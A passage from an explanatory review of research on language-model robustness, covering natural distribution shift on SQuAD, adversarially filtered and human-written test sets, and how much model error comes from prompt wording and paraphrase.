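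CoIN did less well in a broader comparison. In *Prompt-Robust Language Models*, Sadrieh and Štefánik (2026) trained four models with up to 8 billion parameters on 48 datasets, then tested them on eleven datasets from task types left out of training. Each dataset came with several prompt templates. For instance, one asks "What's the best option?" and another begins "Exercise: choose the most plausible alternative." Some templates also change the order of the options.

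Training on many templates beat training on one for most models. The smallest Llama model's score under the worst template rose from 0.21 to 0.36 on a scale from 0 to 1. But whatever the method, the gap between the best and worst templates was still 40–57% of performance. Part of that gap may come from scoring replies by the words they share with the reference answer.

CoIN and a second specialised method, PPCL, mostly did no better than training on one template at a time. Sadrieh and Štefánik examined the models' internal representations to find out why. CoIN is meant to make these similar for prompts with the same meaning. It did so when the answer followed the prompt, as in training, but had little or no such effect when the prompt appeared alone. PPCL penalises a model for assigning different probabilities to answers when only the wording changes. It made both Llama models more consistent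 than any other method on new examples of the training tasks. That advantage disappeared on unfamiliar tasks, where PPCL made the smaller Llama model less consistent than any other method that used several templates.

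## Whether failures on adversarial text resemble failures on ordinary new text

If adversarial failures come only from distribution shift, they should resemble the failures that occur when a question-answering model is applied to a new source of text, such as product reviews instead of encyclopedia articles. Product reviews are not chosen to make the model fail. Researchers can run the same models on both adversarial and ordinary new text to see whether the models that handle one also handle the other, and whether a remedy for one kind of failure helps with the other.

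### SQuAD models on new sources of text

In *The Effect of Natural Distribution Shift on Question Answering Models*, Miller, Krauth and colleagues (2020) built four new test sets for SQuAD, with passages from Wikipedia, New York Times articles, Reddit posts and Amazon reviews of home and kitchen products. They matched the passages to SQuAD's in length and gave crowdworkers the same instructions, interface and inflation-adjusted pay as the original question writers. They then tested more than 100 models submitted to SQuAD's public leaderboard.

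A model can do worse on a new test even if the kind of text hasn't changed. Write L for a model's loss, which measures its average error. S is the original test set, drawn from a distribution D, and S′ is the new one, drawn from D′. The difference between the two losses splits into three terms:

L_S − L_S′ = (L_S − L_D) + (L_D − L_D′) + (L_D′ − L_S′)

- **Adaptivity gap** (L_S − L_D): teams submitted to the same leaderboard for years and may have kept whatever happened to work on its particular questions.
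- **Distribution gap** (L_D − L_D′): the new kind of text may be harder for the model.
- **Generalization gap** (L_D′ − L_S′): the new test set may contain unusually hard or easy questions by chance.

The new Wikipedia set measures the adaptivity gap, because its D′ is almost the same as D. Scores on it differed from the original scores by only 1.5 F1 points on average. XLNet, the top model, lost 2.7 points, and BiDAF lost 0.7. Human readers also lost 2.7 points, so XLNet's larger drop probably reflects slightly harder questions or slightly noisier answer keys, rather than the best models having adapted most to the old test. Chance explains little of the difference in scores, since the margin of error on this set was about 0.6 points.

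| New test set | Average change for models | Change for people |
|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia | 1.5 points | −2.7 points |
| New York Times | −3.8 points | −0.1 points |
| Reddit | −14.0 points | −2.9 points |
| Amazon | −17.4 points | −3.0 points |

The large drops on Reddit and Amazon must therefore come mostly from the text. BERT's score fell from 92.7 on the original test to 80.8 on Amazon, and the score of one version of BiDAF fell from 77.2 to 56.2.

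### What the human scores rule out

The human readers were graduate students and postdocs from the research team. Each practised on 500 SQuAD training questions and compared their answers with the key. The group then answered about 1,000 questions from each test set. The practice makes them a stronger baseline than crowdworkers who have never seen SQuAD answers.

Without human scores for comparison, any drop in a model's score could be blamed on the change in text. People scored 92.1 on Amazon reviews and 92.4 on the new Wikipedia set, so vague reviews don't explain why BERT scored 10 points lower on Amazon than on new Wikipedia. Faulty questions don't explain the drop either. When Miller and colleagues checked 1,839 Amazon questions by hand and removed the bad questions and answers, the average model's score changed by less than 0.1 points.

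The reviews are a distribution shift, but people read the same texts, and the model failed to do something that a competent reader can do. The human scores don't show whether the cause was a data gap or a model weakness, because the readers had presumably been reading online reviews for years, even though they had practised only on questions about Wikipedia.

Miller and colleagues tested whether differences in the questions explained why models scored 14 points lower on Reddit than on SQuAD. They measured each model's score on different types of answer (such as people, places and dates) in SQuAD, then calculated what it would score if those types occurred as often as they do on Reddit. This predicted a loss of only 2 to 3 points. The same calculation for differences in sentence structure predicted 1.9 points, and the kind of reasoning required explained almost none of the loss. Models lost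 less on questions where the crowdworkers agreed on the answer, so some of the difficulty may come from ambiguity.

They also tested models that other teams had trained on six question-answering datasets instead of one. The best of these beat every SQuAD-only model on Reddit and Amazon, as the data-gap explanation predicts. But many of the others gained little or nothing from the extra data, and all of them remained well below the human scores.

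### Adversarial SQuAD compared with the new sources

Miller and colleagues plotted each model's original SQuAD score against its score on a new test, and the points fell nearly on a straight line. They measured the fit with R², the share of the variation in new scores that the line accounts for. They did the same for Adversarial SQuAD, which adds a distracting sentence to each paragraph.

| Test | Points gained per extra point on SQuAD | R² |
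|---|---|---|
| New York Times | 1.02 | 0.97 |
| Reddit | 1.19 | 0.90 |
| Amazon | 1.36 | 0.89 |
| Adversarial SQuAD, one random sentence | 1.48 | 0.79 |
| Adversarial SQuAD, worst of up to five sentences | 1.51 | 0.73 |

Models that do better on ordinary questions also do better on adversarial ones, so the two kinds of failure have something in common. But adversarial scores are harder to predict from SQuAD scores. Two models with the same SQuAD score are likely to do about equally well on newspaper articles, but one may be much more easily distracted by an added sentence. Most of this extra variation remains when the added sentence is chosen at random instead of being the worst one for each model.

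The line is weak evidence of a shared cause, because a better reader will do better on almost any reading test, even if the tests are difficult for different reasons. Adversarial sentences also seem to hurt models more than a natural shift that affects people equally. In Jia and Liang's experiment, adding one random sentence lowered people's scores about as much as the move to Amazon reviews did, but it lowered the models' scores by at least 19 points on average.

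### Whether a remedy for one helps with the other

In *Exploring The Landscape of Distributional Robustness for Question Answering Models*, Awadalla, Wortsman and colleagues (2022) extended the comparison to more than 350 models and 15 datasets other than SQuAD. They fitted a line to the scores of models ordinarily fine-tuned on SQuAD, and called a model more robust if it scored above that line on the other datasets. This separates robustness from general ability, since a better model is expected to score higher on every dataset.

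Two methods based on adversarial training, RXF and FreeLB, left models on the same line as before. If adversarial failures and failures on new sources had the same cause, such training should help at least a little with both. But this test isn't decisive, because FreeLB alters the numbers that represent words inside the model and never shows it a reworded sentence. The survey by Wang and colleagues reports a similar result for images, where robustness to artificial changes gave little or no protection against natural ones.

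Models scored above the line if they had no SQuAD training or saw only a few solved examples in the prompt. When Awadalla and colleagues increased the number of fine-tuning examples for GPT-style models from 16 to 1,024, this advantage shrank. Fine-tuning on one dataset apparently teaches a model patterns that help on that dataset but not on others. The fine-tuned models' size and architecture made little difference, which fits a data gap better than a weakness in a particular design.

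Wu and colleagues found that the benefits of training on one kind of change carried over more to another when the two were alike. They trained small models on thirteen kinds of artificial edit to letters and words, then tested them on passages that Wikipedia's editors had changed. Training on the artificial edits helped, sometimes more than training on real edits did. Both kinds of edit make small changes to an encyclopedia paragraph, so a model could benefit without getting better at reading Amazon reviews.

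### Tests built against a particular model

The comparison is harder when a test contains only examples that a model got wrong. Researchers build such tests mainly by filtering an existing dataset or by asking people to write new questions that the model fails.

AFLite, an algorithm introduced in *WinoGrande* (2019), filters existing examples. According to *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases* (2020), its purpose is to remove examples that contain artifacts, meaning accidental patterns that give away the answer. It works as follows:

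1. Fine-tune a model, called the adversary, on a small part of the dataset, and use it to turn every other example into a vector.
2. Train many simple classifiers on random portions of these vectors, and have each one predict the answers to the examples it didn't see.
3. Calculate each example's predictability, which is the share of these predictions that are correct.
4. Remove the most predictable examples and repeat until few are left to remove.

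If 9 out of 10 classifiers label an example correctly, its predictability is 0.9, and the algorithm would remove it at a threshold of 0.75. But a classifier may succeed because the adversary's vectors capture the example's meaning well, so the algorithm can also remove good examples.

In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) had crowdworkers write the examples. Each worker saw a passage and a label, such as "contradiction", and wrote a hypothesis that fitted the label but that the model might misclassify. If the model classified it correctly, the worker tried again, up to five or ten times. One worker saw a passage that defined melee weapons as weapons for hand-to-hand combat, in contrast with ranged weapons. The worker wrote "Melee weapons are good for ranged and hand-to-hand combat", which contradicts the passage, but the model classified the sentence as following from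 the passage. Other people then checked the labels, and only the errors they confirmed went into the test set.

In *Beat the AI*, Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020) did the same for SQuAD-style questions. People wrote questions to fool BiDAF for one part of their dataset, AdversarialQA, BERT for another, and RoBERTa for the third. The researchers kept a test question only if at least one of three other people gave the same answer as its writer.

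All of these texts can be natural sentences and still form a sample that is unrepresentative of ordinary text. Suppose that models A and B each get 90% of 1,000 ordinary questions right, and a researcher keeps only the 100 questions that A gets wrong. A's score on those questions is 0% by construction. B's score is 1 − P(B is wrong | A is wrong), so it depends entirely on how many errors the two models share.

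| A's errors that B also makes | A's score on the 100 selected questions | B's score on the 100 selected questions | B's score on the other 900 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 (no more than by chance) | 0% | 90% | 90% |
| 50 | 0% | 50% | 94.4% |
| 100 (the same errors) | 0% | 0% | 100% |

The two models are equally good on ordinary questions in every row. If the researcher had selected B's errors instead, B would score 0% and A would appear better.

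BERT was the adversary in the first round of Adversarial NLI, and it scored 0%. RoBERTa, trained on the same two NLI datasets, scored 47.6%, though its lead on ordinary MNLI questions was only about 4 points. Some errors were specific to one trained copy of a model. Bartolo and colleagues retrained their adversaries on the same data from a different random starting point. The original copies had answered none of the questions in their development sets exactly right, but the retrained BERT answered 19.7%, RoBERTa 15.7% and BiDAF 10.7%.

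### Eighteen adversaries on the same questions

Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, measured the effect of the adversary by running AFLite with 18 models on two NLI datasets and two sets of commonsense questions. They adapted the algorithm to remove easy test examples without training on them. They then tested separately fine-tuned versions of all 18 models on each filtered set.

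Stronger adversaries produced harder tests for nearly every model. Most models scored between 80% and 90% on the full MNLI test, but none scored above 45% on the examples left after filtering with the strongest adversary. Guessing would score about 33%. Much of the difficulty is therefore shared between models. If their errors had been unrelated, the other models would have done about as well on the filtered examples as on the full test.

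Nearly every model fell several places in the ranking when the researchers used a copy of the same pretrained model as the adversary to filter the test, and none rose. The order of the other models also changed from one adversary to the next. Phang and colleagues point out that some reshuffling is inevitable when all the scores are close to guessing, since a few lucky answers can then move a model several places. Whatever the cause, the filtered tests are much worse for comparing models than the new sources of text, where models' original SQuAD scores closely predicted their new ones.

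Phang and colleagues found similar signs in the human-written tests. In the second and third rounds of Adversarial NLI, RoBERTa was the adversary and scored well below chance, while most other models scored at about chance. They recommend against using the adversary's own score to measure a test's difficulty.

### Why selection also collects faulty questions

A test built from a model's recorded failures will also include questions the model answered correctly but the answer key got wrong. Suppose that 20 out of 1,000 questions have a wrong key, and that a model answers these 20 correctly but gets 10% of the other 980 wrong. The recorded failures are 98 real errors and 20 correct answers, so the share of faulty questions rises from 2% in the full test to 17% in the selected one. With a stronger model that gets only 5% of the 980 wrong, the share rises to 29%.

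This may be part of what Phang and colleagues saw on MNLI and SNLI, where each example has labels from five people. The stronger the adversary, the less those people agreed about the examples AFLite kept. The examples could be wrongly labelled, ambiguous or difficult enough to cause careless mistakes. AdversarialQA shows a similar trend, with an average human F1 of 78.5 on the questions written against BiDAF and 73.7 on those written against RoBERTa.

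Having other people check the examples removes many of the faulty ones. In Adversarial NLI, the model's answer differed from the writer's label on 18.5% of the hypotheses written, but checkers confirmed an error on only 9.5%. An expert who examined 500 confirmed examples from each round considered 3% to 4% ambiguous or debatable. The confirmed errors are therefore mostly real, though the test contains only about a tenth of what people wrote while trying to fool the model.

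### What selected tests find that random ones miss

The main argument for selected tests is that they find real errors that a random sample would rarely reveal. If a model fails on a construction that occurs in one question out of 1,000, a random test of 1,000 questions has a 37% chance of not including it. Even if it appears once, a single wrong answer won't stand out. A person who suspects the problem can instead write fifty examples of the construction in an afternoon.

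AdversarialQA provides some evidence that these errors are not specific to one model. Bartolo and colleagues trained RoBERTa on 10,000 ordinary SQuAD questions, and it scored an F1 of 22.1 on questions written to fool RoBERTa. When they trained it instead on 10,000 questions written to fool BiDAF, a much weaker model, it scored 39.9, almost as high as the 41.0 it reached after training on questions written to fool RoBERTa itself. The questions that fool a weak model must have much in common with those that fool a strong one.

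BiDAF, by contrast, hardly improved on any of the adversarial questions, whichever ones it trained on. By the reasoning behind inoculation, BERT and RoBERTa failed largely because of a gap in their training data, while BiDAF failed because of a weakness in the model. Researchers can also measure a difference between the adversarial questions and ordinary SQuAD questions without looking at the model's answers. The longest run of words shared with the passage averaged 3 words in SQuAD and 2 in the questions written against RoBERTa, so a model has less to gain from matching words.

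However, what the models learned helped them little on ordinary new questions. The researchers tested them on Natural Questions, a dataset of questions from Google searches that nobody wrote to fool a model.

| BERT's training questions (10,000 each) | F1 on questions written against BERT | F1 on Natural Questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SQuAD | 27.3 | 68.2 |
| Written against BiDAF | 48.8 | 69.8 |
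| Written against BERT | 47.9 | 65.7 |
| Written against RoBERTa | 45.9 | 62.4 |

Training on adversarial questions raised BERT's score on other adversarial questions by about 20 points, but its effect on real searches ranged from a gain of 1.6 points to a loss of 5.8. If both kinds of failure had the same cause, the gains should have carried over better.

### Large language models

*Humanity's Last Exam* (2025), a set of very difficult academic questions, applies the same kind of selection to large language models. Contributors could submit a question with an exact answer only if every model in the check, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1, answered it incorrectly. This guaranteed low scores for those models. Later models do much better. In *FUSE* (2026), a randomly chosen response was correct 52.1% of the time on 649 of the questions, although the researchers had first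 removed questions that no response got right.

The exam also illustrates the problem with answer keys. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports that 16 of 99 physics questions from the exam had reference answers that were incorrect or physically impossible. Nobody knows what share of the submitted questions had faulty answers before the models filtered them, so we can't tell how much of this error rate is due to the filtering.

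How unfair such a test is to the models used as its adversaries depends on how much current models share their errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models are both wrong, they often give the same wrong answer, especially if both are accurate overall. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. If one of these models gets a question wrong, another is therefore more likely to get it wrong too than if their errors were independent.

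But models can agree on wrong answers without failing on the same questions. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a legal question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time, yet at least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the questions. A test made only of questions that all 15 got wrong would contain 1.6% of the original set, and we could learn almost nothing from it about how the models do on the rest. Sung, Gor and colleagues (2024), in *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?*, propose measuring a test against both people and current models, because a test that fooled models one year may no longer be adversarial a few years later.

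In studies of unselected text, large language models also have trouble with natural change. In *Natural Context Drift Undermines the Natural Language Understanding of Large Language Models* (2025), models answered fewer questions correctly as Wikipedia passages moved further in meaning from the versions in their training data. Across models and datasets, accuracy and similarity had an average correlation of 0.68, while people's accuracy didn't depend on similarity. The models' decline resembles the loss of accuracy on arithmetic problems written in rarer words.

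Wu and colleagues' edits lowered scores more outside SQuAD, even though the edits weren't selected for causing failures. Thirteen open models lost an average of 4% of their score on a set of yes-or-no questions, 11% to 13% on the three parts of AdversarialQA, and 22% on DROP, which requires counting and arithmetic. The effects of ordinary edits and adversarially written questions may therefore compound. The DROP figure is less reliable, because editing a number can change the result of a calculation, and humans checked validity only on SQuAD.

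The largest study of natural change, *Measuring Distribution Shift in User Prompts and Its Effects on LLM Performance* (Seegmiller and Preum, 2026), examines changes in what users ask. Seegmiller and Preum divided real conversations with OpenAI's models by date, location and type of user. They trained open models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on one group's prompts and tested them on another's, for example training on Tokyo and testing on California. They compared each model with another that had the same starting point and amount of training, but whose training data included the group being tested. GPT-4o judged which of the two gave the better response.

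Across 192 such comparisons, the model without training data from the tested group lost 73% of the time on average, and 88% of the time when the groups were different types of user. This supports a data gap, since the same base model did better when trained on data from the tested group. But the loss rate doesn't measure how much accuracy dropped, because a model that is very slightly worse on every prompt would lose every comparison. The training responses also came from several OpenAI models, so some of the winners may have done better because they imitated a better model, not because the prompts were more familiar.

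## How much of a model's error comes from wording

Scores on different test sets show how often a model fails, but not whether it could have solved the same problems if they were worded differently. *How often are errors in natural language reasoning due to paraphrastic variability?* (Srikanth, Carpuat and Rudinger, 2024) compares this to testing a child with a word problem that requires adding 7 and 7. A wrong answer could mean that the child misunderstood the story or can't add. Asking for the same sum in several wordings would help to tell which, because a child who can't add will get nearly all of them wrong.

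### Paraphrastic consistency

For one problem, let q be the share of its paraphrases that a model answers correctly. If we pick two paraphrases at random, the model is right on both with probability q² and wrong on both with probability (1 − q)². Srikanth and colleagues add these together and average the result over all problems to get the model's paraphrastic consistency, P_C. Writing E for the average over problems,

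P_C = E[q² + (1 − q)²] = 1 − 2E[q(1 − q)].

If P_C is 1, the model is either right on every paraphrase of a problem or wrong on every one.

If we score a right answer as 1 and a wrong answer as 0, q(1 − q) is also the variance of the model's scores on a single problem. For a model with overall accuracy A, the variance across all problems and paraphrases is A(1 − A), and it splits into two parts:

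A(1 − A) = E[q(1 − q)] + Var(q).

The part within problems, E[q(1 − q)], comes from wording. The part between problems, Var(q), arises because some problems are harder than others. Three models can all score 80% and have very different splits:

| How the model reaches 80% | P_C | Variance due to wording | Errors that another paraphrase would fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right on every wording of 80% of problems, wrong on every wording of the rest | 1 | 0% | 0% |
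| Right on every wording of half the problems and on 60% of the wordings of the other half | 0.76 | 75% | 60% |
| Right on 80% of the wordings of every problem | 0.68 | 100% | 80% |

For the middle model, q(1 − q) is 0 on half the problems and 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 on the other half. The average is therefore 0.12, and P_C is 1 − 2 × 0.12 = 0.76. The total variance is 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, and 0.12 is 75% of that.

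The last column is closer to what most people would mean by the share of this model's errors that wording causes. It gives the chance that the model is right on a second paraphrase after getting the first one wrong, which is E[q(1 − q)] / (1 − A), or 0.12 / 0.2 = 60%. It would be a mistake to read the 75% figure as the share of errors caused by wording.

P_C is also hard to interpret without knowing the model's accuracy. The lowest possible P_C is 0.68 for a model that scores 80%, but 0.905 for one that scores 95%. A P_C of 0.9 would be good for the weaker model and impossibly low for the stronger one. Even a perfectly consistent model can be inaccurate. On one of Srikanth and colleagues' tests, a simple model that only counts words and short phrases had a P_C of 1 but an accuracy of 52%, where guessing would score 50%.

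### Human paraphrases of 1,000 problems

To measure P_C, the researchers built a dataset called ParaNLU from two kinds of inference problem. In defeasible inference, the model decides whether a new sentence makes a hypothesis more or less likely. For example, a woman throws a bowling ball down an alley, and the hypothesis is that she is getting a strike. The new sentence "The bowling ball falls in the gutter first" makes that less likely. In abductive inference, the model chooses the better explanation of what happened between two events. If George decided to buy a TV and it turned out just as he'd hoped, then "he unpacked it and found a cracked screen" is probably the worse explanation.

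Crowdworkers wrote 7,782 acceptable paraphrases of the new sentences and explanations, about eight per problem, and the rest of each problem stayed the same. A paraphrase had to keep the correct answer and fit the situation, but it could change small details, so "The man got a discount" could become "The man saved 10% with a coupon". In a problem about two skateboarders adjusting their wheels, the researchers rejected a paraphrase that had the skateboarders re-waxing their boards. One researcher checked every paraphrase, and three other people who checked a sample of 100 mostly made the same decisions.

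The results for RoBERTa, fine-tuned on each kind of problem, were as follows. The last two columns follow from the accuracy and P_C.

| Problems | Accuracy on paraphrases | P_C | Variance due to wording | Errors that another paraphrase would fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abductive | 81.5% | 86.3% | 45% | 37% |
| Defeasible, everyday scenes | 84.6% | 90.1% | 38% | 32% |
| Defeasible, events and their effects | 77.9% | 87.1% | 37% | 29% |
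| Defeasible, social norms | 87.8% | 91.9% | 38% | 33% |

So RoBERTa would correct roughly a third of its errors if given another paraphrase and repeat the rest. These figures are adjusted because the researchers deliberately chose problems across RoBERTa's whole range of confidence. As a result, it got only about half of the original problems right, and its consistency before the adjustment was 70% to 76%.

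The formula slightly underestimates wording's share because it also compares each paraphrase with itself. If a problem has two paraphrases and the model gets only one right, the two disagree, but q is 0.5, so the formula puts their consistency at 50% rather than 0%. With eight paraphrases, the formula understates disagreement by about an eighth.

RoBERTa was less consistent on human paraphrases than on automatic ones for every kind of problem except social norms. The researchers generated the 7,295 acceptable automatic paraphrases with GPT-3 and a dedicated paraphrasing model. People changed more of the words and sentence structure. They had also seen the whole problem, while the programs were given only the sentence to paraphrase. Tests that use only automatic paraphrases may therefore underestimate how much wording matters. But the human paraphrases were also less similar in meaning to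 the originals. For example, someone who reads about a coupon has to infer that the man got a discount. Some of the variance that the formula attributes to wording may therefore come from small differences in content.

Srikanth and colleagues also tested whether RoBERTa was inconsistent because it relied on accidental clues in the original sentences. They trained a second model on the new sentence without the premise or hypothesis. If that model got a problem right, the sentence probably contained such a clue. RoBERTa's consistency on everyday scenes was 91.4% where a clue was likely and 84.0% where it was not. On social norms, the figures were 90.9% and 93.5%. These clues therefore can't explain all of the inconsistency.

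Pretraining on more text made models more accurate and more consistent, although wording's share of the variance fell little after the first 100 million tokens (words or pieces of words). Fine-tuning on more examples made models less consistent as they learned to tell problems apart. Models fine-tuned on 5% of the examples or less gave the same answer to every problem, so they were perfectly consistent but right about half the time.

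### Variation that has nothing to do with wording

A classifier like RoBERTa gives the same answer each time it reads the same text, but a large language model may not. *Brittlebench* (2026) therefore divides the variance into three parts: the problem's difficulty, the wording, and variation between runs of the same prompt. A researcher who runs each wording only once can't separate the last two, so the measured share for wording is an upper bound. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) uses the same mathematics to separate differences between questions from differences between repeated answers to one question.

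Turning off random sampling removes most, but not all, of the variation between runs. According to *Revealing what benchmark scores hide*, repeated runs of one wording still differed in correctness in 0.2% to 4.9% of cases. Results generally differed more often between wordings than between repeated runs, and only the excess can be due to wording.

### Worst-case scores

Thakur, An and colleagues (2026) report much larger effects in *The Wording Effect*. Their program, BenchDrift, rewords each problem in up to 32 ways, for example by making it more polite, turning it into a story, addressing it to a farmer or a detective, or writing it as a computer program. One language model writes the rewordings, another discards any that change the correct answer, and a third grades the replies. They tested eight open-weight models with 7 to 34 billion parameters on 500 problems from each of three benchmarks: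 GSM8K, MMLU and a set of harder mathematics problems. They report an average of 20.2 accepted rewordings per problem.

They compare a model's reported score, on the original wording, with its worst-case accuracy and its best case, the share of problems it solves in at least one wording. On average, the worst and best cases were 74.7 percentage points apart. Four of the models scored as follows on GSM8K:

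| Model | Worst case | Reported | Best case | Right answers lost in some rewording | Wrong answers corrected in some rewording |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 38.0% | 94.8% | 99.0% | 60% | 81% |
| Phi-4 | 38.2% | 93.4% | 99.2% | 59% | 88% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 18.8% | 82.6% | 97.4% | 77% | 85% |
| Mistral-7B | 2.8% | 48.4% | 91.2% | 94% | 83% |

Thakur and colleagues emphasise that strong models lose far more from rewording than they gain, while weak models often gain more than they lose. This is partly because a model can lose only answers it had right, so Phi-4 could lose up to 93.4 points but gain at most 6.6. The last two columns allow for this by giving losses as a share of right answers and gains as a share of wrong ones. By this measure, the weakest model, Mistral-7B, was the most fragile, with 94% of its right answers becoming wrong under some rewording, compared with 59%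 of Phi-4's.

Worst-case accuracy also falls with each added rewording, even if rewording doesn't make errors more likely. If errors are independent, a model that is right 95% of the time on any wording will be right on all of 20 wordings only 0.95²⁰ of the time, or about 36%. A similar effect could produce Phi-4's score. Thakur and colleagues report roughly 13 rewordings per problem, or 14 wordings with the original. If Phi-4 were right 93.4% of the time on each, independently, its worst-case accuracy would be 0.934¹⁴, or about 38%, which is almost exactly what they measured.

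Rewording may still have lowered Phi-4's accuracy despite that match. Errors tend to cluster on hard problems, and if Phi-4's did, its average accuracy on the rewordings must have been below 93.4% for the worst case to fall to 38%. The main results don't include that average, so we can't tell from them whether rewording hurt Phi-4. Across all eight models, though, rewording clearly did some harm. The mildest type, adding white space, made 11.7% of right answers wrong, and the most damaging did so for 48.9%.

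Tests that use more wordings also find more unstable problems. In Thakur and colleagues' data, the answers to 67.2% of problems changed from right to wrong or wrong to right in at least one rewording. One rewording would have revealed only 30% of those problems, five 74%, and ten 93%. Worst-case scores are therefore comparable only if they use the same number of wordings.

A better baseline is to ask the original question as many times as the reworded versions. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* compared five wordings, each asked once, with one wording asked five times. Using different wordings lowered the share of questions that models got right all five times by 0.5 to 11.3 percentage points, and raised the share they got right at least once by 1.1 to 9.7 points. These effects are much smaller than the gaps in BenchDrift, though testing five wordings would also reveal fewer failures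 than testing 13 or 20.

### Whether the rewordings were valid

Worst-case scores are also very sensitive to faulty rewordings. If 2% of rewordings changed the answer or left out a necessary fact, about a third of problems with 20 rewordings would have at least one faulty rewording, since 1 − 0.98²⁰ is 0.33. A perfect model would then get a worst-case score of about 67%, because the marker would count its correct replies to the faulty rewordings as wrong.

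Thakur and colleagues didn't compare their validator or marker with human judgment, which they call the most important open question about their exact numbers. When they repeated the experiment with different language models in these roles, the average loss fell from 45.9 points to between 34.0 and 36.2. They describe such changes as within the margins of error, but those margins are only about 4 points. Roughly a quarter of the original loss may therefore depend on which models wrote, checked and marked the material. The ranking of the models by fragility hardly changed.

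The paper's opening example raises the same doubt. In the original problem, the first of four books is 31 mm thick, the second is 50 mm, the third is 5 mm thinner than the second, and the fourth is twice as thick as the first, so the total is 188 mm. One rewording turns this into a series of questions, from how much thinner the third book is than the second to the total thickness. As printed, it contains none of the measurements. Phi-4 replied that it had too little information, and BenchDrift counted this as a failure. The paper shortens the rewording with an ellipsis, so the full text may have included the measurements. If it didn't, Phi-4 was right. The problem could extend beyond this example, because rewording problems as a series of questions turned 48.9% of right answers into wrong ones.

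The types of rewording that did the most damage were largely the same across models, with an average rank correlation of 0.77 between pairs of models. Thakur and colleagues conclude that the fragility comes from the rewording, not the model. But the same pattern would appear if some types of rewording often left out facts, since every model would then fail on them.

Other failures look genuine. In one reworded problem, apples cost $3 and oranges $5 at a farmers' market, and a customer takes four apples and two oranges. The answer is clearly still $22, but Qwen3-8B got this version wrong after solving the original. Even when rewording left a problem's length about the same, the model lost 19.6% of its right answers. It also lost 18.5% of the right answers to which it had assigned the highest probabilities, compared with 38.1% of those with the lowest.

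### Right in some wordings or right in all

*Same Question, Different Answers* makes a similar comparison with stricter checks. Faghih and colleagues used an average of about eight paraphrases per GSM8K problem. Three of their models were also in BenchDrift:

| GSM8K | Original wording, BenchDrift | All wordings, BenchDrift | Original wording, Faghih and colleagues | All wordings, Faghih and colleagues |
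|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 82.6% | 18.8% | 84.9% | 52.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 87.6% | 27.6% | 91.0% | 59.6% |
| Qwen3-8B | 48.0% | 4.4% | 93.2% | 62.3% |

The first two models scored about the same on the original problems in both studies, but their worst-case scores differed by more than 30 points between the studies. BenchDrift used more rewordings and more unusual ones, and its checks may have let through more faulty ones. Qwen3-8B scored 48.0% on the original wording in BenchDrift but answered 93.2% correctly in the other study, so BenchDrift may have run or marked it incorrectly, for example by cutting off its replies.

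Faghih and colleagues report two conflicting sets of worst-case figures for GSM8K. GPT-4.1 was right on every wording of 70.0% of problems according to one table and 87.2% according to another. The lower figure fits the other results. Two wordings of the same problem differed in correctness about 8% of the time. Even when a model gets half of a problem's wordings right, two wordings differ only about half the time, so GPT-4.1 must have had mixed results on at least about 16% of problems. It solved 96.5% in at least one wording, so it can't have solved more than about 80% in all of them. The same reasoning favours the lower figures for the three models above.

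Given the 8% disagreement and GPT-4.1's average accuracy of 89.7% across wordings, wording accounts for about 43% of the variance in its correctness, and another wording would fix about 39% of its errors. Across all 13 models on GSM8K, wording accounted for about 42% to 49% of the variance, and another wording would fix about 28% to 42% of errors. These results are surprisingly close to RoBERTa's, given how different the models and problems are. In one respect they are upper bounds on the effect of wording, because they also include variation between runs and any faulty paraphrases.

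Faulty paraphrases made the strongest models look noticeably more sensitive to wording than they were. Faghih and colleagues repeated the GSM8K test with only those paraphrases that GPT-5 also judged equivalent, which raised human agreement from 92.4% to about 97.7%. They measured how often a model's result on the original wording differed from its majority result across the wordings. This rate fell from 3.1% of problems to 2.0% for GPT-4.1 and from 2.7% to 1.4% for GPT-4.1-mini, but stayed at about 13% for GPT-3.5. Strong models make few errors of their own, so the same number of faulty paraphrases accounts for a larger share of their apparent failures.

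The gap between the best and worst cases was often wider on factual questions, such as the short ones in SimpleQA and those in TruthfulQA, which test common misconceptions.

| Model | SimpleQA: all wordings | Original | At least one | TruthfulQA: all wordings | Original | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 25.0% | 38.3% | 49.2% | 58.5% | 76.3% | 85.7% |
| GPT-4o | 7.6% | 19.8% | 31.0% | 40.2% | 56.6% | 72.2% |
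| Qwen3-32B | 1.6% | 4.2% | 8.7% | 44.1% | 65.2% | 75.5% |

Faghih and colleagues interpret "at least one" as the knowledge a model contains and "all wordings" as the knowledge it can reliably use. They argue that a lucky guess is very unlikely when a model writes its own answer, since someone guessing the capital of France would have thousands of cities to choose from. If they are right, many failures happen because the model has an ability but doesn't use it reliably, which still matters to anyone who asks a question only once.

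The argument is weaker for questions with only a few plausible answers. A model that has narrowed a date down to three years and picks one at random for each wording has a 97% chance of being right at least once in nine attempts, even though it cannot identify the correct year. "At least one" therefore overstates knowledge, just as "all wordings" understates reliability, because both measures depend on the number of attempts.

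Models can also fail SimpleQA questions by declining to answer. GPT-4o declined 55.8% of the original questions and 63.6% of the paraphrases, while its wrong answers fell from 24.4% to 19.1%. Some of its inconsistency is therefore in whether it answers at all.

The researchers tried to recover the unused knowledge by asking models to paraphrase each question before answering. On a subset of SimpleQA, six of seven models gave more correct answers, but most of them also gave many more wrong ones. GPT-3.5's correct answers rose from 9.2% to 12.3% while its wrong answers rose from 39.5% to 68.2%, so its answers became less accurate overall. GPT-4.1 had the clearest improvement, from 39.4% to 41.8% correct, with almost no change in wrong answers. This gain is a small part of the gap between its score on the original wording and the share of questions it could answer in at least one wording.

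## Whether sensitivity to wording fades as models improve

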